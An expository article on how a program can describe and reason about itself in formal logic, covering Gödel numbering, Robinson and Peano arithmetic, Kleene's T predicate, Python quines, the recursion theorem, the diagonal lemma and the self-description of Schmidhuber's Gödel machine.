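# How a running program can describe and reason about itself in a formal logic

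## What a program needs in order to reason about itself

A program can reason about itself by proof if its designer gives it a formal language with names for its own code, memory and hardware. The parts of such a language date from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how statements about numbers can represent statements about formulas and proofs, and in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) expressed the workings of computing machines as formulas of logic.

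A small task uses most of these parts. A computer has just started, at step 1, and its program must prove a statement about the contents of its own memory at step 1001. The statement concerns the first eight bits of memory, where the hardware keeps a counter. The counter starts at zero, goes up by one at every step, and returns to zero after 255. The program is stored elsewhere in the same memory and never touches the counter.

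A thousand increments take the counter through three full cycles of 256 and leave it at 232, which is 11101000 in binary. The program's task is harder than this simple arithmetic, because it must produce a proof that another program could check without any information about what a counter is.

### Formulas, axioms and proofs

The proof needs an alphabet, a finite list of symbols. A convenient notation comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, the design of a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. Schmidhuber's alphabet has the usual signs of logic (→, ∧, ∀, ∃) and arithmetic (+, =, <), and also symbols for any part of the machine's memory at any time. The machine state s(t) is everything in memory and registers at step t, and s_{m:n}(t) is bits m to n of it. The statement to prove is therefore

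s_{1:8}(1001) = '11101000'

A formula is a string of symbols that obeys the grammar of the language. A program can check this without knowing what the symbols mean. A formula with no free variables is called a sentence, and it is either true or false.

Axioms are formulas that a proof may use without argument. Two of them describe the counter. If c(t) is the number that bits 1 to 8 spell out at step t, they are

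c(1) = 0

∀t: (c(t) < 255 → c(t+1) = c(t) + 1) ∧ (c(t) = 255 → c(t+1) = 0)

An inference rule produces new formulas from old ones, again by shape. The best known is modus ponens, which produces B from A and A → B. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier entries. The list is a string, so a program can check it line by line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* includes this mechanical check in its definition of a formal system. Here, a formal theory is a formal language together with axioms and rules that allow proofs to be checked this way. However, Turing showed that no machine can decide, for every formula of the standard logic of the day, whether it has a proof.

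One way to prove the counter statement is to derive each value of the counter in turn. Setting t = 1 in the second axiom gives c(2) = 1, setting t = 2 gives c(3) = 2, and so on, a thousand times. This proof has at least two thousand lines, one for each instance of the axiom and one for each result. The program writing it runs on the same machine as the counter. Even if the program wrote one line per step, which is very optimistic, it would finish around step 2000, long after the counter had reached 232 and moved on.

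Induction gives a shorter proof. The program proves that c(t) is always the remainder of t − 1 on division by 256. This holds at step 1, and if it holds at one step, the second axiom implies that it holds at the next. Setting t = 1001 then gives the predicted value. The length of this proof hardly depends on how far ahead the program is predicting.

Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, is built around this way of arguing. It has a handful of axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. Then, for every formula φ(x) in its language, it has the axiom

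φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)) → ∀x φ(x)

That makes infinitely many axioms, which sounds like a problem for mechanical checking but isn't, since a program can easily tell whether a given formula has this form. (To handle the counter, the scheme must also admit formulas that contain the symbol c, or else someone must define c in purely arithmetical terms.)

The counter is an easy case because only the hardware changes it. If the task had asked about bit 900, where the program writes its results, the two axioms above would not help. The proof would also need the program's instructions, so the axioms would have to include a description of the program doing the proof.

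### Text, state and behaviour

"The program" can mean the text (the instructions as written), the state (the contents of memory and registers at one moment), or the behaviour (everything that happens over the whole run).

Turing's first example machine has all three in miniature. It prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, with a blank square after each, and its table of instructions has four lines. Turing turned the table into a string of letters and then into a 47-digit number, 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. That number is the text. The state, which Turing called the complete configuration, consists of the symbols on the tape, the square that the machine is scanning, and its current internal condition (which of the four lines it will use next). After a thousand moves the tape carries 250 zeros and 250 ones, and the machine stands on square 1001, about to begin its table again.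 The behaviour is the endless sequence 010101…

For a machine like this one, which takes no input, the text determines the behaviour, but different texts can produce the same behaviour. Turing pointed out that adding a line the machine never uses gives a longer number for the same sequence. It is also possible to have the text without knowing the behaviour. In *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, Aaronson describes a program, only a few lines long, that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it ever halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

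Two thought experiments help show how much a state must include. Turing imagined a person computing by hand who stops after every step and leaves a note of instructions for resuming. The note and the symbols on the paper together determine everything that follows. In *A Case against the GO TO Statement* (1968), Dijkstra similarly asked programmers to imagine stopping a process after an arbitrary action, and to consider what data they would have to fix in order to redo the process up to that point.

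Dijkstra also observed that a value in memory means little until one knows how far the process has got. Suppose a program counts people entering an empty room by adding one to n each time. Between registering a new arrival and performing the addition, n is one less than the number of people in the room. So a sentence about memory needs a time label, and s_{1:8}(1001) has one. Dijkstra thought the step count alone was a poor label, because it is practically useless for identifying all the moments when n is one short. Hardware axioms use it anyway because they describe the effect of a single cycle. A proof about what a program achieves, rather than which bits it flips, therefore has to derive more meaningful labels for the program's progress.

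Turing had in effect solved the first task in general form. His notation has one formula for "in configuration x, the symbol on square y is S" and others for each line of the machine's table. For every n, one can then prove a correct description of the n-th configuration from the table and the starting position.

If a program can rewrite itself, its text is part of its state and may change from one step to the next. Schmidhuber therefore writes p(1) for the software the machine starts with. A theorem about p(1) describes the program at step 1 and does not automatically apply to any code that has since replaced it.

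### Using a sentence and mentioning it

To reason about its own proofs, a program needs names for formulas as well as for bits. Ordinary written language names expressions by putting them in quotation marks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the standard examples "Jim went to Paris", which uses the name to refer to a man, and "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions the name to refer to the word itself. Replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" usually keeps a true sentence true, but not when the word is mentioned, as in "'Bachelor' has eight letters", which becomes false after the replacement.

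Arithmetic has no quotation marks, so Gödel used numbers to name formulas. He assigned a number to each symbol of the alphabet and combined the numbers in a string into a single one, giving every formula a code from which a program can recover it. Turing's 47 digits likewise encode a table of instructions. Logicians write ⌜φ⌝ for the code of φ. The details of the scheme hardly matter so long as a program can translate in both directions. Operations on formulas then correspond to functions on numbers. For example, putting "not" in front of a formula corresponds to a function that takes ⌜φ⌝ to ⌜¬φ⌝.

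Since 2 + 2 is 4, a proof may replace one with the other wherever an arithmetical formula uses them, but not inside corner quotes. ⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝ and ⌜4 = 4⌝ are different numbers because the quoted formulas are different strings.

For the program with the counter, "bits 1 to 8 will hold 11101000 at step 1001" is a claim about its memory. "The formula with code n has a proof of under a hundred lines" is a claim about its own theory, and its truth doesn't depend on what the counter does. The usual notation makes these two kinds of claim easy to confuse. Logicians abbreviate "the theory has a proof of φ" as □φ, which looks as though it contains φ itself. The course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warn that this is misleading, since □φ contains only the code of φ. Writing □φ asserts that a certain string, a proof of φ, exists, without yet asserting φ.

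### Consistent is less than sound

A correct proof is only as reliable as the theory it is written in. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic, this is equivalent to having at least one sentence that the theory doesn't prove, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. Every sound theory is consistent because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true.

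The converse fails because consistent axioms can still be wrong about the hardware, sometimes through a simple mistake. Suppose an engineer writes the counter axiom incorrectly, so that it says the counter goes up by two at each step. The axioms contain no contradiction, but they prove that the counter will be at 208 when it will actually be at 232. Someone could correct the axiom by checking the hardware.

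A less tractable case arises inside pure arithmetic. Take PA and add one axiom, "PA is inconsistent", spelled out as "some number is the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1". Aaronson calls the result the "self-hating theory". If PA is consistent, then so is this. Had the extra axiom led to a contradiction, PA could have turned that into a proof of its own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules such a proof out for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic. Yet the new theory proves in a single line that PA is inconsistent, which is false if PA is consistent. (Ordinary set theory proves that it is.)

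The theory proves that some number is the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1, yet for any particular number, however large, it correctly proves that this number is not. Aaronson imagines asking for details of the number and learning that it is greater than 10^500,000, or than any other bound one names, without ever reaching a contradiction.

Suppose a machine checks every PA proof in turn and sets a flag if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. The self-hating theory proves that the machine will eventually set the flag. If PA is consistent, the machine never sets it, so a program that relied on the theorem and waited for the flag would wait forever.

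Any consistent theory with basic arithmetic still gives only correct answers about the flag at step 1001, because the run up to a given step is a finite calculation that the theory can reproduce, and a wrong answer would contradict the right one. It is also reliable when it proves that a flag never goes up, since a single step with the flag up would refute the claim. The simplest false claims it can prove are that something will happen "sooner or later". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the missing guarantee 1-consistency, which amounts to proving no false claims of this simple existential kind. The opening task therefore needs only consistency, provided the axioms describe the hardware correctly, but a program that has to determine whether a computation will ever finish needs more than consistency.

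### Where the trouble comes from

Three further difficulties arise when a theory describes the same machine that writes the proofs. First, if a language can mention its own sentences and has a truth predicate that obeys the obvious rules, some sentence is equivalent to the denial of its own truth (the liar sentence), and a contradiction follows. Second, by Löb's theorem, a theory with enough arithmetic that proves "if φ is provable, then φ" for every sentence φ also proves every sentence. Third, memory can change while a program reads it. Schmidhuber's example is the instruction pointer, the register that marks the machine's place in its code, which the reading routine itself changes many times before it finishes reading.

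## Writing programs and their runs as statements of arithmetic

The axioms for the counter used c(t), a symbol that exists only to describe one machine. The language of PA has no such symbol, only 0, S (for "the next number after"), addition, multiplication, =, <, the signs of logic, and variables that stand for natural numbers. These are still enough to describe every formula, every proof, and every run of every program.

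### From strings to numbers

A simple way to turn strings into numbers is to read them as numerals in an unusual base. Valmari (2014), in *A Simple Character String Proof of the "True but Unprovable" Version*, uses an alphabet of 53 characters: the small letters, the ten digits and 17 signs such as = and ( and ~, which means "not". Numbering them from 1 to 53 in the order of Valmari's list makes a 1, b 2, v 22, the digit 0 27, and the equals sign 39. The code of a string is the number its characters spell in base 53, so the code of a=b is

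1·53² + 39·53 + 2 = 4878

The next number, 4879, is the code of a=c. No character has the value zero, so every natural number is the code of exactly one string. Counting up from 0, the code of the empty string, eventually reaches every string, though most are gibberish.

The open textbook *Incompleteness and Computability* (Zach, 2019) uses another scheme, the traditional one of multiplying powers of primes, where the exponent of 2 gives the first symbol, the exponent of 3 the second, and so on. The equation v0=0 then has a code with more than 450,000 digits. In base 53, its code is 3,353,231. The size doesn't matter for proofs about formulas, since nobody has to write the numbers out, but it would matter for a program that had to store them.

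Almost everything one does with strings involves joining them end to end. Joining a to =b means shifting the code of a by two places and adding the code of =b, which is 2069. This gives 1·53² + 2069 = 4878 again. The shift needs a power of 53, and the language of arithmetic has no sign for powers. Valmari's solution uses the fact that 53 is prime. A number k is a power of 53 exactly when every factor of k except 1 is a multiple of 53:

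∀x∀y (k = x·y → x = 1 ∨ ∃z x = 53·z)

If two strings have codes x and y, the code of the first followed by the second is k·x + y, where k is the only power of 53 that satisfies k + y ≤ 53·y + 1 < 53·k + y. Multiplying x by k shifts the first string past the second. So "z is the code of string x followed by string y" is a formula about addition and multiplication.

### Formulas and proofs as numbers

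A string is a formula if it can be built from simpler pieces by the rules of the grammar. For example, ¬(0=0) is a formula because it ends the sequence 0=0, ¬(0=0), in which each entry is either an equation or the result of applying a permitted construction to earlier entries. In arithmetic, codes replace the strings, so a number x is the code of a formula if some sequence of codes ends in x and follows the same rules. The sequence never needs more entries than the formula has symbols, or any entry larger than x, so a finite search always determines whether x is the code of a formula.

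Proofs can be encoded in a similar way. Let Prf(d, y) mean "d is the code of a proof of the formula with code y". If modus ponens is the only inference rule, this is true when d encodes a sequence that ends in y and every entry is either the code of an axiom or follows by that rule from two earlier entries. Checking whether a number is the code of an axiom also takes finitely many steps, even for PA.

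Zach covers a system with more rules, in which proofs branch like trees. The code of each step records the codes of the smaller proofs it depends on, its conclusion, and a number from 1 to 16 that identifies the rule. Each rule needs its own test. For the rule that derives A ∧ B from A and B, the test can be done without using the meaning of ∧. It checks that the final formula consists of an opening bracket, the conclusion of the first smaller proof, the sign ∧, the conclusion of the second, and a closing bracket.

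The provability predicate □ is now easy to define: the formula with code y is provable if ∃d Prf(d, y). Gödel's 1931 paper defines Prf 45th in a list of definitions and provability 46th. Gödel noted that provability was the only one on the list for which he could not claim a mechanical test. A program given d can check whether d is a proof of y, but without d the program has to search, and it can never conclude that further searching is useless.

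### Packing a run into two numbers

The definitions of formula and proof both begin with "there is a sequence of numbers". Variables in arithmetic stand for single numbers, so a formula cannot express this directly. Valmari's strings offer one way around the problem, since a string can hold a list with separators between the entries. Gödel's own solution was a function that reads a sequence of any length out of just two numbers:

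β(a,b,i) = a mod (1 + (i+1)·b)

Entry i of the sequence is the remainder when a is divided by 1 + (i+1)·b, where a and b stay fixed and i = 0, 1, 2, ….

Take a machine whose entire memory is a single bit. It starts at 1 and flips the bit at every step, so after 0, 1 and 2 steps it holds 1, 0 and 1. The pair a = 85, b = 2 encodes this run. With b = 2, the divisors are 3, 5 and 7, and

85 = 28·3 + 1

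85 = 17·5 + 0

85 = 12·7 + 1

The number 85 is easy to find. It has to leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 or 7, and therefore by 21, so the candidates are 1, 22, 43, 64, 85 and so on. The first multiple of 5 among them is 85. Dividing 85 by the next divisor, 9, leaves remainder 4, which is not a bit. The pair does not record where the run ends, so any formula that uses it has to specify the length.

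Such a pair always exists. Suppose the entries are k₀, …, kₙ. Let j be one more than the largest of n, k₀, …, kₙ, and let b be j!, the product of all the numbers from 1 to j. Every divisor is then larger than the remainder it has to leave. No two divisors share a prime factor either. If a prime p divided both 1 + (i+1)·b and 1 + (m+1)·b, with i and m different, it would divide their difference, (i−m)·b. It cannot divide b, because 1 + (i+1)·b would then leave remainder 1 on division by p. So it must divide i−m, whose size is at most n and so less than j. But then p is less than j and divides b, which is a contradiction. Since no two divisors share a factor, the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that some number a leaves all the required remainders.

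For the bit-flipping machine, this recipe gives a = 533 and b = 6, though the smaller pair a = 85 and b = 2 also happens to work. The numbers grow quickly. For the first thousand steps of the counter from the previous section, the recipe can produce a value of a with about 2.6 million digits.

### The formula for the flipping bit

The expression β(a,b,i) = r is an abbreviation. Written out, it is

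r < 1 + (i+1)·b ∧ ∃q a = q·(1 + (i+1)·b) + r

"The machine holds 1 after two steps" is then

∃a∃b ( β(a,b,0) = 1 ∧ ∀i<2 ∃u∃v (β(a,b,i) = u ∧ β(a,b,i+1) = v ∧ u + v = 1) ∧ β(a,b,2) = 1 )

The first part gives the starting state, the middle part gives the machine's rule, and the last part gives the state after two steps. In the rule, u + v = 1 means that the bit flips, because two natural numbers add up to 1 only if one is 0 and the other is 1. To prove the formula, a program can substitute 85 for a and 2 for b and check the three divisions.

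Replacing both 2s with t and the final 1 with r gives a formula for "the machine holds r after t steps". For this machine, the bit is 1 exactly when t is even, which has a much shorter formula, ∃k t = k + k. But finding that formula requires some understanding of what the machine does. The long formula is built directly from the starting state and the rule for a single step, so the method also works for programs that nobody understands.

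### Any program, any number of steps

A larger machine has more in its state than one bit, but its state is still a finite string and therefore has a code. Let Start(p,x,c) mean that c is the code of the state in which program p begins on input x, and let Step(p,c,d) mean that one step of p leads from state c to state d. For a Turing machine, checking Step involves finding the right line of the table and comparing two strings around the scanned square. "Program p, started on x, is in state s after t steps" then becomes

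∃a∃b ( Start(p, x, β(a,b,0)) ∧ ∀i<t Step(p, β(a,b,i), β(a,b,i+1)) ∧ β(a,b,t) = s )

(The β terms inside Start and Step are again abbreviations, as in the formula for the single bit.)

If p is the code of Turing's alternating machine and t is 1000, the formula is true for exactly one s, the code of the machine's configuration at that time. The same formula works for all programs because p is a variable. A program can even substitute its own code for p if it can obtain that code, which the diagonal lemma and the recursion theorem make possible.

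Stephen Kleene introduced a standard version of this idea in 1943. Kleene's T predicate, T(e,x,h), is true when h encodes the complete run of program e on input x, from start to halt. Checking T takes a finite number of steps because h contains the whole run. A function U extracts the program's output from h. "Program e halts on input x" is therefore ∃h T(e,x,h), and "program e never halts on input x" is ∀h ¬T(e,x,h).

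### What Robinson arithmetic can prove

To use these formulas, a program needs axioms that prove them as well as a language that can express them. Surprisingly few axioms are enough. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which Raphael Robinson set out in 1950, is PA without induction. Three of its axioms are that 0 is not the next number after any number, that different numbers have different next numbers, and that every number except 0 is the next number after some number. The other four are rules for calculating sums and products, two for each. Zach adds a definition of <.

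Q is very weak. It cannot prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y, or even that no number is its own successor. But it can do any particular calculation:

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = SS(2 + 0) = SS2 = 4

It can also handle "for all i less than 2", because for any fixed number n it can prove that the only numbers less than n are 0, ..., n − 1. Here that leaves only the cases i = 0 and i = 1, which it can handle separately.

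These abilities are enough for Q to represent every computable function. A formula A(x,y) represents a function f in Q if, whenever f(n) = m, Q proves A(n,m) and also proves that no other y satisfies A(n,y). Conversely, if A(x,y) represents f, a program can compute f(n) by going through all the proofs in Q until it finds one of A(n,m) for some m. PA and standard set theory have stronger axioms and prove more about programs, but Zach points out that even they represent exactly the same functions as Q.

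Q therefore proves every true statement that a program halts. If program e halts on input x, then some number h encodes the run. T(e,x,h) is then a true statement that a finite calculation can check, so Q proves it, and ∃h T(e,x,h) follows in one more step. For example, Aaronson's program for testing Goldbach's conjecture halts if the conjecture is false. In that case Q can refute the conjecture, even though Q can't prove that x + y = y + x.

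"Provable" here means provable in principle. Q writes the number 85 as a 0 with 85 copies of S in front of it. For the counter's first thousand steps, the obvious proof would have to write out, in this notation, a number with millions of digits, which would take far more symbols than the universe has room for. The short proof from the previous section used induction, which Q lacks. A practical system would include induction and direct symbols for its memory, as Schmidhuber's design does.

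### Programs that never halt

If a program never halts, Q proves ¬T(e,x,0), ¬T(e,x,1), ¬T(e,x,2) and so on for every number. A proof that the program never halts must cover all of these cases. Because the proof is finite, it cannot check them one by one and must use a reason that applies to all of them. Turing's alternating machine is an easy example. It never halts because every line of its table leads to another line, and PA can turn this into a proof by induction.

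For some programs that never halt, no such proof exists. Suppose that a consistent theory containing Q proved every true statement of the form "e never halts on x". Then a program could decide whether e halts on x by running e on x while searching the theory's proofs for one that it never halts. Exactly one of these would succeed, because Q proves that e halts on x whenever it does, and a consistent theory cannot also prove that it never halts. But no program can decide halting in general. If one could, we could write another program that takes a program number e, checks whether e halts when given its own number, and does the opposite. Given its own number, this program would halt if and only if it didn't.

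Adding axioms that prove one of the missing statements still leaves others unprovable, because the same argument applies to the enlarged theory. For example, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that a machine searching for a PA proof of 0 = 1 will never find one.

Claims with a fixed time limit, like the one about the flag at step 1001, don't have this problem, since even Q proves such a claim if it is true and its negation if it is false. For a program that reasons about itself, "my code will still be intact at step 1001" is therefore a much safer claim to try to prove than "my code will always be intact", which may be true but unprovable. The program also has no general way to tell in advance whether its search for a proof will succeed, because a test for provability in Q would also be a test for halting, as Zach shows. Q has only finitely many axioms, so we can join them into a single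 sentence O, and Q proves A exactly when pure logic proves O → A. This gives another way to prove Turing's result that no machine can decide which formulas of standard logic have proofs.

### Addition alone is too little

Representing programs and their runs in arithmetic requires both addition and multiplication. Presburger arithmetic, which Mojżesz Presburger introduced in 1929, has induction but no multiplication. It is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine for every sentence in its language whether the theory proves it. The theory therefore can't represent all computations, because if it could, this algorithm could be used to decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

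The obstacle is that the beta function multiplies the unknown q by an expression containing the unknown b. Presburger arithmetic can multiply an unknown only by a fixed number, as in 3·q, which is q + q + q. That is enough for the two small machines so far. The formula for the flipping bit, ∃k t = k + k, uses only addition, and the counter's value after t steps is the remainder when t is divided by 256, which requires multiplying only by the fixed number 256. A program could therefore answer many questions about these machines automatically, although in the worst case the time needed grows at least doubly exponentially with the length of the question.

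Multiplication without addition, known as Skolem arithmetic, is decidable too. So is addition with an extra function that gives the largest power of 2 dividing a number. But adding the corresponding function for 3 as well makes it possible to define multiplication, and with it every computation. The boundary is therefore quite close to simple arithmetic, and Zach describes Q as just barely strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem. (Some theories with weaker forms of multiplication can even prove their own consistency.)

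### Strings without the numbers

Anyone who has followed the remainders may wonder why programs should use numbers at all. Valmari's main language has variables that stand for strings, and its only operation is joining them. "x occurs somewhere in y" is simply ∃u∃v y = uxv. In this language, a run can be a string of its own. The claim that the flipping bit holds 1 after two steps becomes

∃r∃m ( r = "1"m"1" ∧ (m = "0" ∨ m = "1") ∧ "00" does not occur in r ∧ "11" does not occur in r )

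and the string 101 makes it true. For a Turing machine, Valmari records each moment as the tape to the left of the machine's head, the tape from the head onwards, and the number of the machine's internal condition. A move to the right takes a character from one piece of tape and puts it on the other. A halting run is a string of such records, with separators between them, in which each record follows from the one before by a rule of the machine.

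Strings have one drawback that numbers don't, which is that mentioning a formula that contains quotation marks requires awkwardly putting quotation marks inside quotation marks. Valmari writes \1 for an inner quotation mark and \0 for a backslash, much as programmers do, and then needs a rather long formula to express that one string is the encoded form of another.

The languages of strings and arithmetic are equally expressive. Any statement about strings can be translated into arithmetic by replacing each string with its base-53 code and the joining of strings with the formula for k·x + y. For the other direction, Valmari cites earlier work on simulating arithmetic with strings, including a 1946 paper by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Schmidhuber's use of strings over a finite alphabet therefore makes the Gödel machine's formulas easier to write, but it doesn't remove the limits on proof.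 Valmari shows that any proof system for the string language whose theorems a machine can list either proves something false or fails to prove something true.

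## How a program can contain its own description

A program needs its own code before it can substitute that code into the formula for "program p is in state s after t steps". A program can contain its own code, although this looks impossible at first. A complete description of the program would be part of the program, so it seems that it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, describes the difficulty in terms of construction, where building a machine that outputs its own description seems to require already having the finished machine.

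A program can contain an incomplete description of itself together with instructions for completing it. This avoids the regress that would arise if the program had to contain a literal copy of its whole text.

### A program that prints itself

This line of Python prints exactly its own text, without opening its source file:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The line gives the name s to a string of 16 characters, `s=%r;print(s%%s)`, and then prints the value of `s%s`. Python's % operator, used between two strings, fills a gap in the left string with the right string. The string s is a template with one gap, %r, which Python fills with the right string in quotation marks. In a template, %% stands for a single percent sign.

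The expression `s%s` inserts the template into its own gap. The output is `s=`, followed by the template in quotation marks and then `;print(s%s)`, and it matches the program's 31 characters.

The template describes everything in the program except the template itself, which the program can produce by putting quotation marks around a string it already has. The program therefore both uses the template, by following it as a pattern, and mentions it, by quoting it. Programmers call such programs quines, after W. V. Quine.

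In the late 1940s, John von Neumann found the same solution for a machine that builds copies of itself from loose parts. The machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier, which duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller, which operates the other two. The blueprint describes these three parts but not itself. The copier duplicates the blueprint, the constructor builds a new machine from one copy, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, match this design to a Python quine. Filling in the template corresponds to the constructor, `%r` to the copier, and `print` to the controller.

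Von Neumann's machine can also have an extra part with some other function. If the blueprint describes that part too, the copies inherit it. In the same way, a program can do something with its own text other than print it. This one prints 41, the number of characters it has:

`s='s=%r;print(len(s%%s))';print(len(s%s))`

Here `len` appears twice, once in the template and once in the working part. Zhang and colleagues argue that self-referential systems always pay this price, so that every new function has to appear in both places. However, it is possible to avoid most of the duplication. Python can run a string as a program, using `exec`, and then the string can serve as both the description and the working part:

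`s='print("s="+repr(s)+";exec(s)")';exec(s)`

This program also prints itself (`repr` adds the quotation marks). Any further instructions need to appear only once, inside the string, so a long program needs little extra code to obtain its own text.

### The recursion theorem

These tricks do not depend on Python. Kleene proved in 1938 that whatever a program can compute from a text, some program computes from its own text. The theorem is usually stated more abstractly. For any computable function f that turns every program into a program, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), meaning that on every input, either both give the same output or neither halts.

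Let f(x) be a program that contains the text x as a constant and carries out some task with it. The recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program e that behaves the same as f(e), so e carries out the task on its own text. If the task is to print x, e prints itself. If the task is to count the characters of x, e prints its own length. A designer can therefore write a program as though its text were already available in a variable.

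Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives a short proof. For any program x, let q(x) be the text of the following program:

For any program x, we can build a second program that takes an input z and runs x on x's own text. If that run halts, the second program treats the output as a program and runs it on z.

Let f be a computable function that maps every program to a program, and let q(x) be the text of a program that, on input z, runs x on x and then runs the resulting program on z. Computing q(x) only requires inserting x into a fixed template, so q always gives an answer, even when running x on x would never finish. Now let b be a program that computes f(q(x)) from x, and let e be q(b). On input z, e first runs b on b, which gives f(q(b)), or f(e). It then runs f(e) on z, so e and f(e) behave alike.

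The two programs need not have the same text. Higuchi's example is the function that adds 1 to a program's number. No number equals itself plus 1, but the theorem still applies, so there are two programs with consecutive numbers that compute the same function.

A program can carry out each step of the proof and so compute e from f. *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (2016) lists this as a separate theorem. Turing machines have no instruction for calling themselves, but *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) explains that the recursion theorem makes this possible, because a machine that has its own text can simulate itself on a new input.

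### The diagonal lemma

The corresponding result for formulas says that for every property α(y) that the language can express, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves

G ↔ α(⌜G⌝)

The proof needs a function that applies a formula to its own code. If x is the code of a formula with one free variable, let d(x) be the code of the sentence that results from putting the number x in place of that variable. A program can easily compute d, so Q has a formula D(x,y) that represents "y is d(x)". Now let

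β(v) = ∃y (D(v,y) ∧ α(y))

The formula β(v) means "the sentence with code d(v) has property α". Let b be the code of β, and let G be β(b). The code of G is d(b), by the definition of d. Q proves that d(b) is the only y for which D(b,y) holds, so Q proves that G is equivalent to α(⌜G⌝).

The two proofs match step by step:

| Step | Recursion theorem | Diagonal lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a task | a transformation f of programs | a property α of codes |
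| Apply a text to itself | q(x): "run x on x, then run the result" | d(x): put x into the formula with code x |
| Combine the two | b computes f(q(x)) from x | b is the code of β(x), "d(x) has property α" |
| Apply b to itself | e = q(b) | G = β(b), with code d(b) |
| Result | e behaves like f(e) | G is provably equivalent to α(⌜G⌝) |

In the Python program, `s%s` is the self-application, and the template already contains the instruction to perform it.

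The construction is not circular. Luo and Xu (2026) point out in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* that the formula β is complete before anyone substitutes its code into it. Yanofsky derives both theorems from a single scheme that goes back to a 1969 paper by F. William Lawvere. Yanofsky identifies the functions that insert codes into formulas and programs as the key to self-reference, but leaves open how the two kinds of function are related. Both insert one string into another, which any text editor can do.

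The lemma guarantees that G and α(⌜G⌝) are provably equivalent, but not that they have the same meaning, as Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues (2017) stress in *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics*. For instance, 0 = 0 is provably equivalent to "the code of 0 = 0 is greater than 0", because both are theorems, yet 0 = 0 is not about its own code. The G from the proof is more plausibly about itself, because it contains a description of its own code, d(b).

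### A sentence about its own provability

The method works in English too. Quine used it for a version of the liar sentence, and a harmless variant is:

"Contains eighteen words when appended to its own quotation" contains eighteen words when appended to its own quotation.

The sentence is true, as anyone can check by counting. It refers to itself without using the words "this sentence". It mentions a nine-word phrase and describes what to do with it, and following that description produces the sentence itself.

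For a sentence of arithmetic, take α(y) to be "the formula with code y has no proof in PA", or ¬∃z Prf(z,y). The diagonal lemma then gives

G = ∃y (D(b,y) ∧ ¬∃z Prf(z,y))

where b is the code of the same formula with a variable in place of b. G does not contain its own code as a numeral. It couldn't, because the numeral for n has more than n symbols, and a sentence that long has a code larger than n. G contains the smaller number b, from which a program can calculate the code of G, just as the Python program contains a template shorter than itself.

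Suppose PA proved G. Some number would encode the proof, and PA could check it and prove that G has a proof. But PA also proves that G is equivalent to the statement that G has no proof, so PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, G has no proof and is true. Ruling out a proof of ¬G requires a stronger assumption, 1-consistency. If PA proved ¬G, it would also prove the false statement that G has a proof, and 1-consistency excludes this kind of error.

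A small change to G gives a sentence that matters more to a program with limited time. Let C be equivalent to "C has no proof in PA with fewer than 10^100 symbols". Yanofsky credits sentences of this kind to Rohit Parikh. If PA is consistent, C is true, because if C had a shorter proof, PA would also prove that this proof exists, which would refute C. C is also provable in PA by checking the finitely many shorter strings one by one, but every proof of C has at least 10^100 symbols.

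Yet PA has a fairly short proof that C is provable. If C had no proof, it would be true, and checking all the shorter strings would prove it. So a program may easily prove that a proof exists even if it has no prospect of writing that proof down.

### The Gödel machine's copy of its initial program

The Gödel machine's initial software, p(1), must contain a description of the machine's hardware and of p(1) itself. Schmidhuber wrote that this is "no fundamental problem" because some software may include a program that can print that same software. The recursion theorem supplies the steps missing from this explanation.

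The hardware description causes no regress. It is a finite list of rules for how memory changes from one step to the next, and these rules are the same whatever program the machine runs. A designer can put them into the template like any other text. For the software, let f(x) be a complete proof-searching program that contains x as a constant and can turn any part of x into an axiom about the machine's memory at step 1. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that does the same with its own text. If the designer loads e as p(1), its axioms about its initial text are true. (In this way it can supply initial-state axioms such as s_{7:9}(1) = '010', to use Schmidhuber's example.)

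The recursion theorem guarantees that e and f(e) give the same results, but e takes longer because it first has to run b on b. A Gödel machine's utility can depend on how long its computations take, so its proofs must start from the text of e and the hardware rules, and cannot treat f(e) as an exact substitute. This is possible because e has its own text, including the part that runs b on b.

### Why a machine cannot store its whole state

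A program's text is only part of the machine's state. Even a program that can print its own text cannot store a word-for-word copy of the entire state in the machine's memory. If the memory has n bits, the copy would take all n, leaving no room for the program that is supposed to use it.

Compression can give some states, but not all, a unique shorter description. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, but there are only 2^n − 1 strings with fewer than n bits. With three bits, for example, there are eight states and seven shorter strings, including the empty one.

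However, the states a machine actually reaches often have short descriptions. If the machine takes no input, then its initial contents, its hardware rules and the number 1001 determine every bit of memory at step 1001. The initial contents may also be easy to describe, for example as a short program followed by zeros. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a large language model's self-description would not have to be an uncompressed copy of every weight.

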